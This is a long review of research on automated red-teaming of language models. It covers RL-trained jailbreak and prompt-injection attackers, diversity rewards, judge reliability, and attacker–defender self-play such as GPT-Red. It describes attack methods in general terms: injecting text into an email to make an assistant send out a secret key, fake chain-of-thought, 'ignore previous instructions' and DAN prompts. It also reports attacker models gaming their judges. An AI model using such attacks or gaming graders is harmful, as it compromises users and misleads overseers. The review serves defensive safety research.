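At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated what the attacker should obtain from how it should obtain it. A language model wrote thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and earned more for attempts that differed from its earlier ones:

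*R*_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Two attacks on the same goal share much of their meaning, which would hide differences in method when their embeddings are compared. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the directions that encode the goals from each embedding and rewarded differences in what was left, which they call style. They multiplied this reward by scores for success, closeness to an example attack and brevity, so that an attacker could not do well while neglecting any of them. The brevity score was necessary because the attacker had learned to add arbitrary text, which made its prompts look more diverse.

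The attacker models were about the size of GPT-3.5. They made ten attempts against GPT-4 Turbo at each of 654 goals not used in training. The success rates below are the share of attempts that OpenAI's moderation tool judged successful. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differ more from one another.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
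| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The later versions handle the trade-off much better than the curiosity bonus, whose success rate also varied greatly between runs. Beutel and colleagues add that the attacks it produced looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their variety score.

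Their own attackers, by contrast, mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool rather than achieve their assigned goals. The judge found that replies achieved the assigned goal 15% of the time for the single-attempt version and 3% for the versions rewarded for differing. On indirect prompt injections, where the only test of success was the question specific to each goal, the full method succeeded 35% of the time and the untrained attacker 2%. Giving an attacker varied goals seems to help only if the reward depends on achieving them.

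### Repairing the target as the attacker learns

All these methods adjust the attacker's reward while the target stays the same. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the target so that old attacks stop working. In the two-strategy example, suppose repairing the target cuts role-play's success rate from 60% to 5%. Translation, which succeeds 10% of the time, is now the better strategy, so the reward that used to discourage it starts to encourage it.

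Their procedure runs in rounds, five by default. In each round, the researchers train the attacker against the target, save every prompt that works, and then train the target to refuse those prompts. Before the next round, they return the attacker to its original weights, because an attacker that has specialised in one weakness tends to keep returning to it. After the last round, they train a new attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds.

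Yun and colleagues added this procedure to a GFlowNet attacker and tested it on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also repaired a target with prompts from one method and attacked it with the other. The plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target repaired with Active Attacks prompts, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target repaired with GFlowNet prompts. They report this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from attacks on different targets, and the ratio is so large mainly because one of them is close to zero.

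After repair with 1,024 prompts from Active Attacks, the four targets resisted 99.7% of attacks from all the methods tested, compared with 91.0% after repair with GFlowNet prompts and 82.9% with prompts from the novelty bonus. Prompts collected against the 1.5-billion-parameter model could also be used to repair nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The repairs added only about 6% to training time. All of this requires retraining the target, which a developer can do but an outsider testing a commercial model cannot.

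It is also unclear how long a changing target keeps an attacker's attacks varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the loss of variety, but by iteration 24 the attacks were no more varied than those of attackers facing a fixed target. Training against many defenders at once may preserve more variety.

### Searching over strategies

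In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sought varied strategies directly, rather than relying on varied prompts to contain them. One model proposes strategies, and another applies each strategy to a particular request. Before the rewritten prompt is sent to the target, automatic checks test whether the strategy is too similar to earlier ones and whether the prompt still makes the original request. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty, so redundant strategies use no queries. Liu and colleagues (2026) later called this dynamic strategy pruning.

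Strategies that pass the checks rarely succeed at first, so AUTO-RT also gives partial credit. It sends each prompt to the target and to a copy with weakened safeguards. The reward is 0 if both refuse, 1 if only the weakened copy complies and 2 if both comply.

Liu and colleagues tested AUTO-RT and other methods on 16 open models, using HarmBench requests not used in training. They averaged the success rates of the best 100 strategies from each method, and AUTO-RT had the highest average on 13 models. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised the success rate from 6% to 48% on Gemma 2 2B and from 32% to 56% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 14.6% to 15% on Llama 3 8B. On R2D2, a model trained to resist automated attacks, an untrained attacker shown a few examples did better than AUTO-RT (27% against 12%).

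Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, used a single attacker and changed its reward in stages. The attacker first imitates 2,000 examples based on a public collection of jailbreaks. It then trains without a target, earning one point for a prompt that keeps to the request and up to one more for differing from the others in its group. It faces a target only in the last stage, starting with a badly weakened copy and moving through two stronger ones. A successful prompt then earns one point plus its variety score, and a failed prompt earns nothing. The attacker therefore can't collect reward for prompts that are new but useless, as it can when a novelty bonus is simply added to the reward.

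On HarmBench requests, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded about 65% of the time on average across eight targets. The best earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies by trial and error, reached 52%. The gap was similar on GPT-4o (62% against 49%) and Claude 3.5 (36% against 25%). Without the imitation stage, Jailbreak-R1's average fell to about 56% and its variety score from about 0.97 to 0.87. Much of its variety seems to come from the human jailbreaks it first imitated. Guo and colleagues found that later training raised success but reduced variety, even though their staged rewards slowed mode collapse.

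*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws on the many jailbreaks people have already written. It uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics gathered from the internet, all taken from the public collection WildJailbreak. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combined requests and tactics at random and asked an attacker model to turn each combination into a prompt. One request and two tactics can combine in more than eight trillion ways, so a random search wastes most of its attempts.

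Zymet and colleagues left the attacker untrained and instead trained a tiny network, with about 2,200 weights, to choose the combinations. For each attempt, the network predicts a score for each of 500 random candidates and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then draws a random value for each candidate from a bell curve centred on the predicted score, with a width that reflects the uncertainty. The candidate with the highest value goes to the attacker. An uncertain candidate has a wider curve, so it sometimes beats one with a better predicted score. The result of the attempt then updates the network, which cannot pick a successful combination again. One setting controls the width of the curves, and so how much the network explores.

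The table shows what 10,000 attempts found against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with one tactic per attempt.

| Method | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Network that explores more | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Network that explores less | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The network that explored less had nearly three times as many successes as the one that explored more, but those successes covered fewer distinct requests. The more exploratory network beat random combination on every measure with almost no increase in similarity. Results against Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B followed the same pattern. In a separate test on 400 HarmBench requests, with up to 150 attempts at each, the method succeeded on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, compared with a published figure of 67.2%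 for AutoDAN-Turbo. These target models are old. The method can only recombine tactics already recorded, so it suits a developer who wants to check known weaknesses thoroughly.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) built in variety beforehand by training ten attackers, one for each style (such as slang, role play or historical scenarios). A selection rule then learned which attacker to use on a given target. The choices depended on the rule, which casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that they reveal where each model is weakest. On GPT-4o, a rule that kept exploring chose historical scenarios most often, while a greedier one used slang for 46% of its attempts. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the greedier rule used uncommon dialects 71% of the time and the other rule about 10%. The greedier rule may have settled on whatever worked early, which would be mode collapse in the choice of attacker.

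### Different wording, same weakness

Most of these results rely on automatic measures of variety, most commonly the average distance between the embeddings of successful prompts. This measure takes little compute, but it depends heavily on subject matter. Two role-plays, one asking about poisons and the other about stealing cars, may have embeddings that are far apart even though a single fix could stop both. A role-play and an encoded message that both ask about poisons may be closer together, even though they exploit different weaknesses. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes embedding distance as confounded by intent in this way, and reports that attackers can reach high success rates while producing near-duplicate attacks on each request.

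Yun and colleagues noticed that the GFlowNet attacker's prompts were well spread by embedding distance, but many were rewordings of a question about finding someone's home address. They therefore proposed a "categorical distance", which labels each prompt with a category of harm, such as privacy or violent crime, and measures how often the labels differ. This detects an attacker that keeps requesting the same kind of harm, but would miss one that used a single role-play to request every kind.

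Counting strategies is closer to what a developer needs, but the count depends on how finely the strategies are divided. Zymet and colleagues grouped the 1,414 successful tactics from their more exploratory network by similarity and found nine families, including fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation.

An attacker will exploit whichever measure it is rewarded for. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two methods that kept the attacker's choice of words more random, but manual inspection found that neither meaningfully restored the variety of attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that attackers could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training.

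The newest methods therefore try to reward new strategies directly. PIPETTE keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and gives a higher reward for attacks that it does not yet cover. It updates the dictionary during training so that the attacker does not keep getting the higher reward for a strategy it has already found. CoFiBreak uses a model to sort attacks into a fixed list of strategies, then rewards varied content within each one. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest earlier method, and broke 98.8% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts. However, its fixed list has no category for strategies that nobody has thought of, which developers would most want to know about.

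Liu and colleagues tested for variety without defining what counts as a strategy. They repaired each target against the first batch of attacks and then attacked it again. If the repair stops the new attacks too, the attacker was probably exploiting the same weakness throughout. On Gemma 2 2B, AUTO-RT's success rate barely changed after the repair (48.2% before and 47.9% after), whereas the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know than any measure of distance between texts, but its results also depend on the quality of the repair. On R2D2, AUTO-RT's success rate rose from 12% to 42% after a repair that was meant to make the target safer.

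## Controlled tests of rewards, judges and instructions

Most comparisons between attackers test one complete method against another. AUTO-RT, for example, differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in several ways, so its higher success rate can't be credited to any one of them. A few studies instead change only one part of the setup.

### Varying the attacker's set-up

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of an existing attack, RL-Jailbreaker. The attack trains a small neural network rather than a language model. At each step, the network picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The program then inserts harmful questions from AdvBench into the template and sends the resulting prompts to the target model.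 The attack resets after a fixed number of steps, called an episode.

The program scores an answer by comparing its embedding with that of a reference answer from a model without safety training. The attack succeeds if the similarity is at least 0.7 and the answer contains no stock refusal phrase.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared two rewards. The dense reward is based on the similarity, so a near miss still gets some reward. The attacker gets the sparse reward only when the similarity exceeds 0.7. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

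| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The dense reward did better on the two Llama models by about four percentage points, with overlapping confidence intervals. The sparse reward did better on the other two models by 10 and 17 points, with no overlap. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards work badly on models that refuse more, because the attacker rarely receives any reward. This matches the problem described earlier but doesn't fit the table very well. Unmodified requests succeeded about as rarely on Qwen3 as on the smaller Llama, yet the sparse reward had its largest advantage on Qwen3.

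The formulas in the paper's appendix suggest another explanation. They define the dense reward as the highest similarity among the questions tried in parallel, divided by the length of the episode. The sparse reward is the share of those questions that succeeded, excluding refusals, which is almost exactly how the study measures success. If the experiments used these formulas, the two rewards differed in what they measured as well as in how often they were given. An attacker with the dense reward could then score well by getting one good answer and neglecting the other questions.

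When the researchers added safeguard models, which screen prompts and answers, the dense reward outperformed the sparse one in every combination. This is less surprising, because blocked requests earn nothing under a sparse reward. The runs were also short, at 10,000 steps, because three-stage screening takes a lot of compute, and the sparse reward might have caught up with more training.

For the other components, the paper plots its results without giving figures:

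- **Episode length.** Longer episodes (up to 50 steps) helped against the Llama models, while 5 steps worked best against Qwen3. Length made almost no difference against Tiny Aya.
- **Training questions.** Training on 20 questions gave the best results on all four targets. Five questions did worst, and the full set of 520 did worse than 20.
- **Ways of rewriting.** Adding five more rewriting operations lowered success, probably because the network had more to explore with the same amount of training.
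- **Bonus for success.** An extra reward for passing a similarity threshold made no measurable difference, except that Qwen3 was slightly easier to attack without it.
- **Algorithm.** PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO, performed about as well as DDQN (Double Deep Q-Network), which learns to predict the reward that each possible action will bring.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that the set-up matters more than the algorithm, and that dense rewards and long episodes are the main drivers of success. The claim about the set-up rests on a comparison of only two algorithms, and it depends on what counts as the set-up. The paper counts the number of training questions as part of the algorithm, yet that was one of the few choices with a consistent effect on every target. The claim about dense rewards and long episodes is too strong, since each helped on some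 targets and hurt or made no difference on others.

Other controlled comparisons also count against the claim. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt five red-teaming methods on one shared version of PPO, so that they differed only in their novelty bonuses and constraints. Training was more stable with 256 attempts collected before each update than with 32 or 64. Removing both the drift penalty and LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights, badly damaged the one method for which the paper describes this test. Removing the penalty alone did little harm, although Zheng and colleagues call both necessary. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, as both attacker and target, so the sizes of these effects may differ in newer models. But with a newer attacker, Hu and colleagues gained 16 percentage points by replacing GRPO's usual weighting, about as much as the largest effect of the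 reward in the table.

A bad choice of either reward or algorithm can probably ruin an attacker, and neither seems to matter reliably more. All four targets in the systematic study had four billion parameters or fewer. The study varied one component at a time, so it cannot show how the components interact.

### How an attacker learns to fool its judge

Mohammedalamen and colleagues print an abridged example of a successful attack that raises doubts about their measure. The question was how to teach children to access and use firearms. After 18 steps, the smaller Llama model gave an answer with a similarity of 0.93 to the reference. The printed part is mostly gun-safety advice, such as checking local laws, storing weapons safely and finding a qualified instructor. The attack overcame a refusal, but it is hard to see what harm the answer would do.

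An attacker can come to specialise in prompts that draw high-scoring but useless answers. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain how to fold a paper crane, and the judge scores answers for a cooperative tone and numbered steps. One prompt draws an answer with four steps: choose suitable paper, prepare it carefully, make the necessary folds in the right order, and adjust the result until it looks like a crane. The judge gives this answer 80 out of 100, although nobody could fold a crane from it.

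If one prompt in ten gets an empty answer of this kind, one in a hundred gets real instructions, and the judge scores both at 80, about 91% of the attacker's reward comes from empty answers. Training then mostly reinforces the prompts that produce them, even if the attacker has no intention to deceive. Empty answers may well be easier to get in practice, since safety training aims to stop the target from revealing the folds, which an empty answer doesn't do.

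In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and let it write both the term that the target should output and the surrounding prompt. The attacker soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Its score rose, but the increase was not evidence of whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scoring rules that closely match real success, and reading the attacks as well as tracking the score.

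Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of judges with human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. They tested four widely used judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Many did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of one group of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of the corresponding group from a larger Gemma model.

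The title slightly overstates the problem. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. A judge could do badly on this sample and still be accurate across all replies. But the disputed replies matter most for training an attacker, because they are the ones that earn reward.

Even attacks that involve no training can benefit from the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request and keeps the reply the judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it will probably find a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that people had confirmed.

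The GCG-REINFORCE attack adds the judge's score to the string search used by GCG. Human ratings showed no clear rise in harmfulness as the search went on for the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tracked, although replies should have become more harmful if the score were a good guide. On Llama 3.1 8B, one judge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for GCG but only 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, which is no better than chance. We would expect this drop if the search had found replies that confuse judges, but the drop doesn't prove that it did.

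Adding a second judge is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because judges' mistakes overlap. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining one did much worse than usual, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) names reward hacking as a basic limit of its method, and addresses it with a separate judge at test time and a comparison with human ratings. The human comparison is more reassuring, since the separate judge may share the mistakes of the one used in training.

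### Rubrics, programs and human reviewers

A strict rubric, like the one in the curriculum experiments, would catch the empty crane answer. But a judge that can't tell correct folds from wrong ones may give full marks to detailed instructions with the wrong folds. Padmakumar and colleagues tried an eight-billion-parameter model and the target itself as judges with their model-written rubrics. Neither is likely to spot an error that the target makes because it lacks the correct information.

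A judge can also reward an attacker for eliciting real misbehaviour that was not its goal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safeguards of a financial-services system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In their example, the attacker's goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake. The target instead gives out somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge records a success. Rewarding this leak teaches the attacker to pursue something other than its goal.

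The bank's team searched the verdicts of its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, for successes whose written explanations suggested this mistake. They found 274, and one of the researchers confirmed that the attack had missed its goal in every case. Because the team picked out suspicious cases, the count does not show how common the mistake is. A specialised model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274. It also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had recorded in a broader set of attacks, but nobody checked how many of those were real. Another small model, trained to copy Opus's verdicts, matched them 92% of the time, but it may have copied Opus's mistakes as well.

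Programs are more reliable where success has a simple definition. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must hide a piece of personal information, such as a phone number, from a detector. It can cheat by leaving the number out or changing a digit, so the bank's program gives no reward unless the original value is present. Requiring an exact match makes cheating hard, but it also rejects valid attacks that write the value in unusual characters. Looser checks wrongly reject some attacks and wrongly accept others. On 800 examples written by the attacker, a text-recognition program missed 19% of the values that were present and reported 5% of those that were absent. Jev's error rates were 3% and 2.5%.

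Such a program confirms that the attack was valid, but most jailbreaks have no equivalent test of whether the answer is useful. The StruQ case also shows that a score can be computed correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

Human reviewers can notice things that nobody wrote into the rules, but they are slow. A single run of the curriculum experiments produced 25,600 prompts, so people can realistically check only a sample. Reviewers who check only the recorded successes, as Schwinn and colleagues did, will never find the successes that the judge missed. Reviewers also need a good standard. Schwinn and colleagues asked their labellers whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work, so instructions for folding a paper crane would count as a full success even if every fold were wrong.

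It is sensible to use a program wherever one can decide whether an attack succeeded, a strict rubric elsewhere, and people to check samples of both successes and failures during training. A check at the end can show that an attacker has fooled its judge, but by then the training is wasted. It is less clear how much a better judge would improve the attacker, because Liu and colleagues at the bank compared judges only on recorded attacks and did not retrain the attacker with a different judge.

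### Forty-five versions of the instructions

People also decide what an attacker looks for when they write its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the harms named and whether they gave examples. Some were a single line and others were more than 500 words.

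For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations had given to human red-teamers, including those from Anthropic's crowdworker study. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For autonomy, the general version named only that kind of harm, the middle one named the loss of copyright, and the most specific added the example of reproducing a long passage from a particular novel.

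The same attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each version and revised them after reading the target's replies. The attacks on five open models totaled 22,500, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
|---|---|
| Harm named in general terms | 18.3% |
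| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| Narrow harm plus a specific example of it | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples of what to try | 21.7% |
| Without such examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

On average, very general and very specific instructions both succeeded more often than those in between. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, however, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. It rose again only for psychological harm, from 16.0% at the middle level to 22.7% at the most specific. Each kind of harm had just one specific example, so this rise may reflect how the targets handled that one request.

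The advantage of general instructions may also come from easier requests rather than better attacks. An attacker told to cause any physical harm can choose something mild that the target will readily discuss, while one told to seek a lethal harm cannot. The results for GLM-5.2, one of the targets, are consistent with this explanation. Attacks seeking physical harm succeeded on it 13.9% of the time with general instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the narrower kinds.

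The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove them. The rewriting kept them in the original sets of instructions that had them and left them out of the rest. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute sets gave examples, so the 7-point gap compares those two sets with the other three. Definitions appeared only in the Institute's set and in one from Meta. Meta's original also limited messages to 30 words and told people to avoid clearly offensive wording. If those rules survived the rewriting, they could have reduced success by themselves. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this kind of confounding. It also affects the results for length, which they measured only after the rewriting.

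In the paper's statistical model, the measured features of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in success, or 10% together with the target, the kind of harm and the original set. A typical change of target altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. Both figures are rough because there were only five targets and three kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

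The main patterns held when an unnamed frontier model replaced the attacker and, separately, the target. At the least, an organisation that reports few successful attacks for some kind of harm should publish the instructions it used, since different wording might have produced more.

None of this shows how instructions affect a trained attacker, because GLM-4.7-Flash was prompted, not trained. An attacker trained for hundreds of steps might learn to ignore the wording of its instructions, or might exaggerate a small initial preference, as happens in mode collapse. The instructions were also written for people, who may respond to an example or a definition differently from a language model.

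### Cause, and the question of pay

When researchers change only the reward or the kind of harm, they can attribute a reliable difference in the results to that change. This makes the reward comparison and the specificity test stronger evidence than the results for examples and definitions. Their findings may still not hold for other target models. The better reward for attacking Llama was the worse one for attacking Qwen3, so a developer with another target would have to run the test again.

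These experiments provide even less evidence about the effects of paying people. A training reward is a number used to change an attacker model's weights. The model can't turn down the job, stop early because the pay is poor, or keep a discovery for a better offer. Payment can affect whether people take part, how long they continue, and whether they report what they find, as well as what they look for.

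The exercises behind the five sets of instructions paid differently. One paid $38 for taking part in a study, another paid $2,000 for ten hours of professional work, and a third offered prize money. But they also differed in their participants, targets and rules, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of money. Feffer and colleagues marked incentives as not applicable in the simulations.

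To measure how pay affects red-teaming, a study would have to randomly assign similar people to different payments, give them all the same target, instructions and time limit, and count the distinct weaknesses that independent reviewers confirmed. A bonus for each new kind of attack might have discouraged Anthropic's crowdworkers from reusing templates, but there was no comparison group on different pay.

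## An attacker and its defenders trained together: GPT-Red

In the experiments described so far, the target usually stayed the same while the attacker improved. Active Attacks repaired its target, but only between rounds. Self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other in a single run, so both improve. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, and then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run on record. It took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

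Self-play is attractive because each side produces training material for the other. People can write only so many attacks, and a model can learn to resist those while remaining vulnerable to others. An attacker that keeps learning can keep producing attacks that the current defender fails to resist.

### Smaller systems that came first

An early system, *MART* (2023), improved an attacker and a target in rounds. The attacker wrote prompts for the latest version of the target, and the researchers fine-tuned the target to answer them safely. They selected good outputs and trained on those, without using reinforcement learning. After several rounds, rule-breaking answers had fallen by 84.7% according to an automatic judge, but only by 53.7% according to people. *SEAS* (2024) also refined an attacker and a target in repeated stages, using data that the models generated.

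Self-RedTeam, the method introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), uses one model that switches between attacking and defending. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. A defender could beat every attacker in such a game by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two sides have different aims, not exactly opposite ones. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models, each with its own reward.

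AdvGRPO, which Microsoft researchers present in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also uses two models and mixes harmless requests in with the attacks. On an attack, the defender earns 1 − *A*, where *A* is the judge's score for how fully the answer achieves the attacker's harmful goal. On a harmless request, it earns *H*, a score for helpfulness. With equal numbers of each, a defender that refused everything would average about 0.5, while one that refused only the attacks would approach 1.

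The two models take turns training, for ten steps each. The Microsoft team first trained the attacker alone, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, so a defender facing an untrained attacker soon dominates. With a weak attacker, nearly every attack also gets the same score, which gives both models little to learn from.

Removing a model's own refusals did not make it a good attacker. A 14-billion-parameter model altered this way succeeded on 22.5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 with a single prompt, about the same as the unaltered model. AdvGRPO training raised the figure to 79.1%.

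The table compares versions of one seven-billion-parameter defender. The first three columns of figures show the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the defender answered.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
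| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused more harmless requests on XSTest than AdvGRPO did. AdvGRPO's advantage on harmless requests is uncertain, because on another set of them its defender trained against the larger attacker answered only 88.8%, compared with 94.4% for AdvGame and 99.2% for the original model. The Microsoft team also took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from the AdvGame paper instead of rerunning those methods.

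The DAN column is the most informative about self-play. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. Training against the larger attacker cut the attack success rate by three quarters on HarmBench but by less than two fifths on DAN. AdvGRPO's attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings, and the Microsoft team suspects this left the defender poorly prepared for anything else.

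### One round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red applies the same idea to far larger models and to agents that read email, browse the web and write code. The steps below use an email assistant as an example.

1. The training program picks a task, such as replying to an email, along with a starting conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the assistant send a secret key to an outside server.
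3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tests it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the results of the tests.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the limits, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the task.
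7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The limits on GPT-Red are meant to match what a real attacker could do. It is allowed to change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's standing instructions. Without these limits, it could learn to win by editing parts of the system that no outsider can reach.

GPT-Red is usually given the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. After a test, it is sometimes also given everything the defender did, and often the probability of each piece of the defender's output. Those probabilities can show that a failed draft came close to working, which a record of failures alone cannot. An outsider would rarely see this much of a commercial product, though Wallace and colleagues call their attacker realistic.

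Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker broke more test cases when it revised each draft in light of the last result than when it made independent attempts. GPT-Red can also write a program that tries many versions at once. OpenAI had used a similar arrangement for an earlier attacker, which it trained to find injections against its Atlas browser. CyberScoop reported that this attacker sent its drafts to a simulator that showed how the browser's agent would respond to them.

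Most of GPT-Red's scenarios are converted from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models' ordinary abilities. This gives the attacker a wide range of realistic settings, which grows as OpenAI adds new tasks.

### What each side earns

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red earns its reward if the final attack stays within the limits and achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the injection and still finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing to work whenever something looks suspicious. If the email assistant notices the malicious text and gives up on the reply, both the attack and the defender have failed.

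Direct injections often have a simpler, zero-sum reward. For example, a developer message tells the defender never to reveal a PIN, and GPT-Red writes a user message to extract it. A program checks whether the PIN appears in the answer, and whichever side succeeded gets the reward.

Even grading code can reward the wrong thing. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the rules forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The code treats the Chinese characters as a violation and counts the attack as successful, although few people would call this a security failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. A defender trained on these attacks may learn how the code applies a rule as well as some real caution.

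Scoring a jailbreak requires a judge that can assess content, so OpenAI uses a rubric that measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score, while the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or by giving a safe version of the help. The attacker gets partial credit when an answer reveals only some of the forbidden information.

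Two filters block easy ways of raising the score. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answers might look very harmful but give the user no new information. The other rejects prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This keeps the attacker's prompts close to what people might really type, but may also exclude some of the odd encodings and strange text that have worked as jailbreaks.

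### Patches, new attacks and many defenders

Wallace and colleagues used smaller training runs on direct injections to study how the attacker and defender adapt to each other. The attacker was an internal model that rarely refused requests, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a method that worked, fell as the defender learned to resist that method, and rose again when the attacker found another.

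The attacks also became more elaborate. Early ones mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's reasoning so that it treats the attacker's text as its own, appeared only later. Ye and colleagues, whose work on role confusion is described earlier, found the same weakness independently, so the evidence for it does not come only from OpenAI.

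A rising and falling success rate could also mean that neither side was making lasting progress, with the attacker returning to old methods once the defender had lost its resistance to them. To test for this, Wallace and colleagues ran attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, including the early ones, which is hard to explain if the attackers were losing their old skills.

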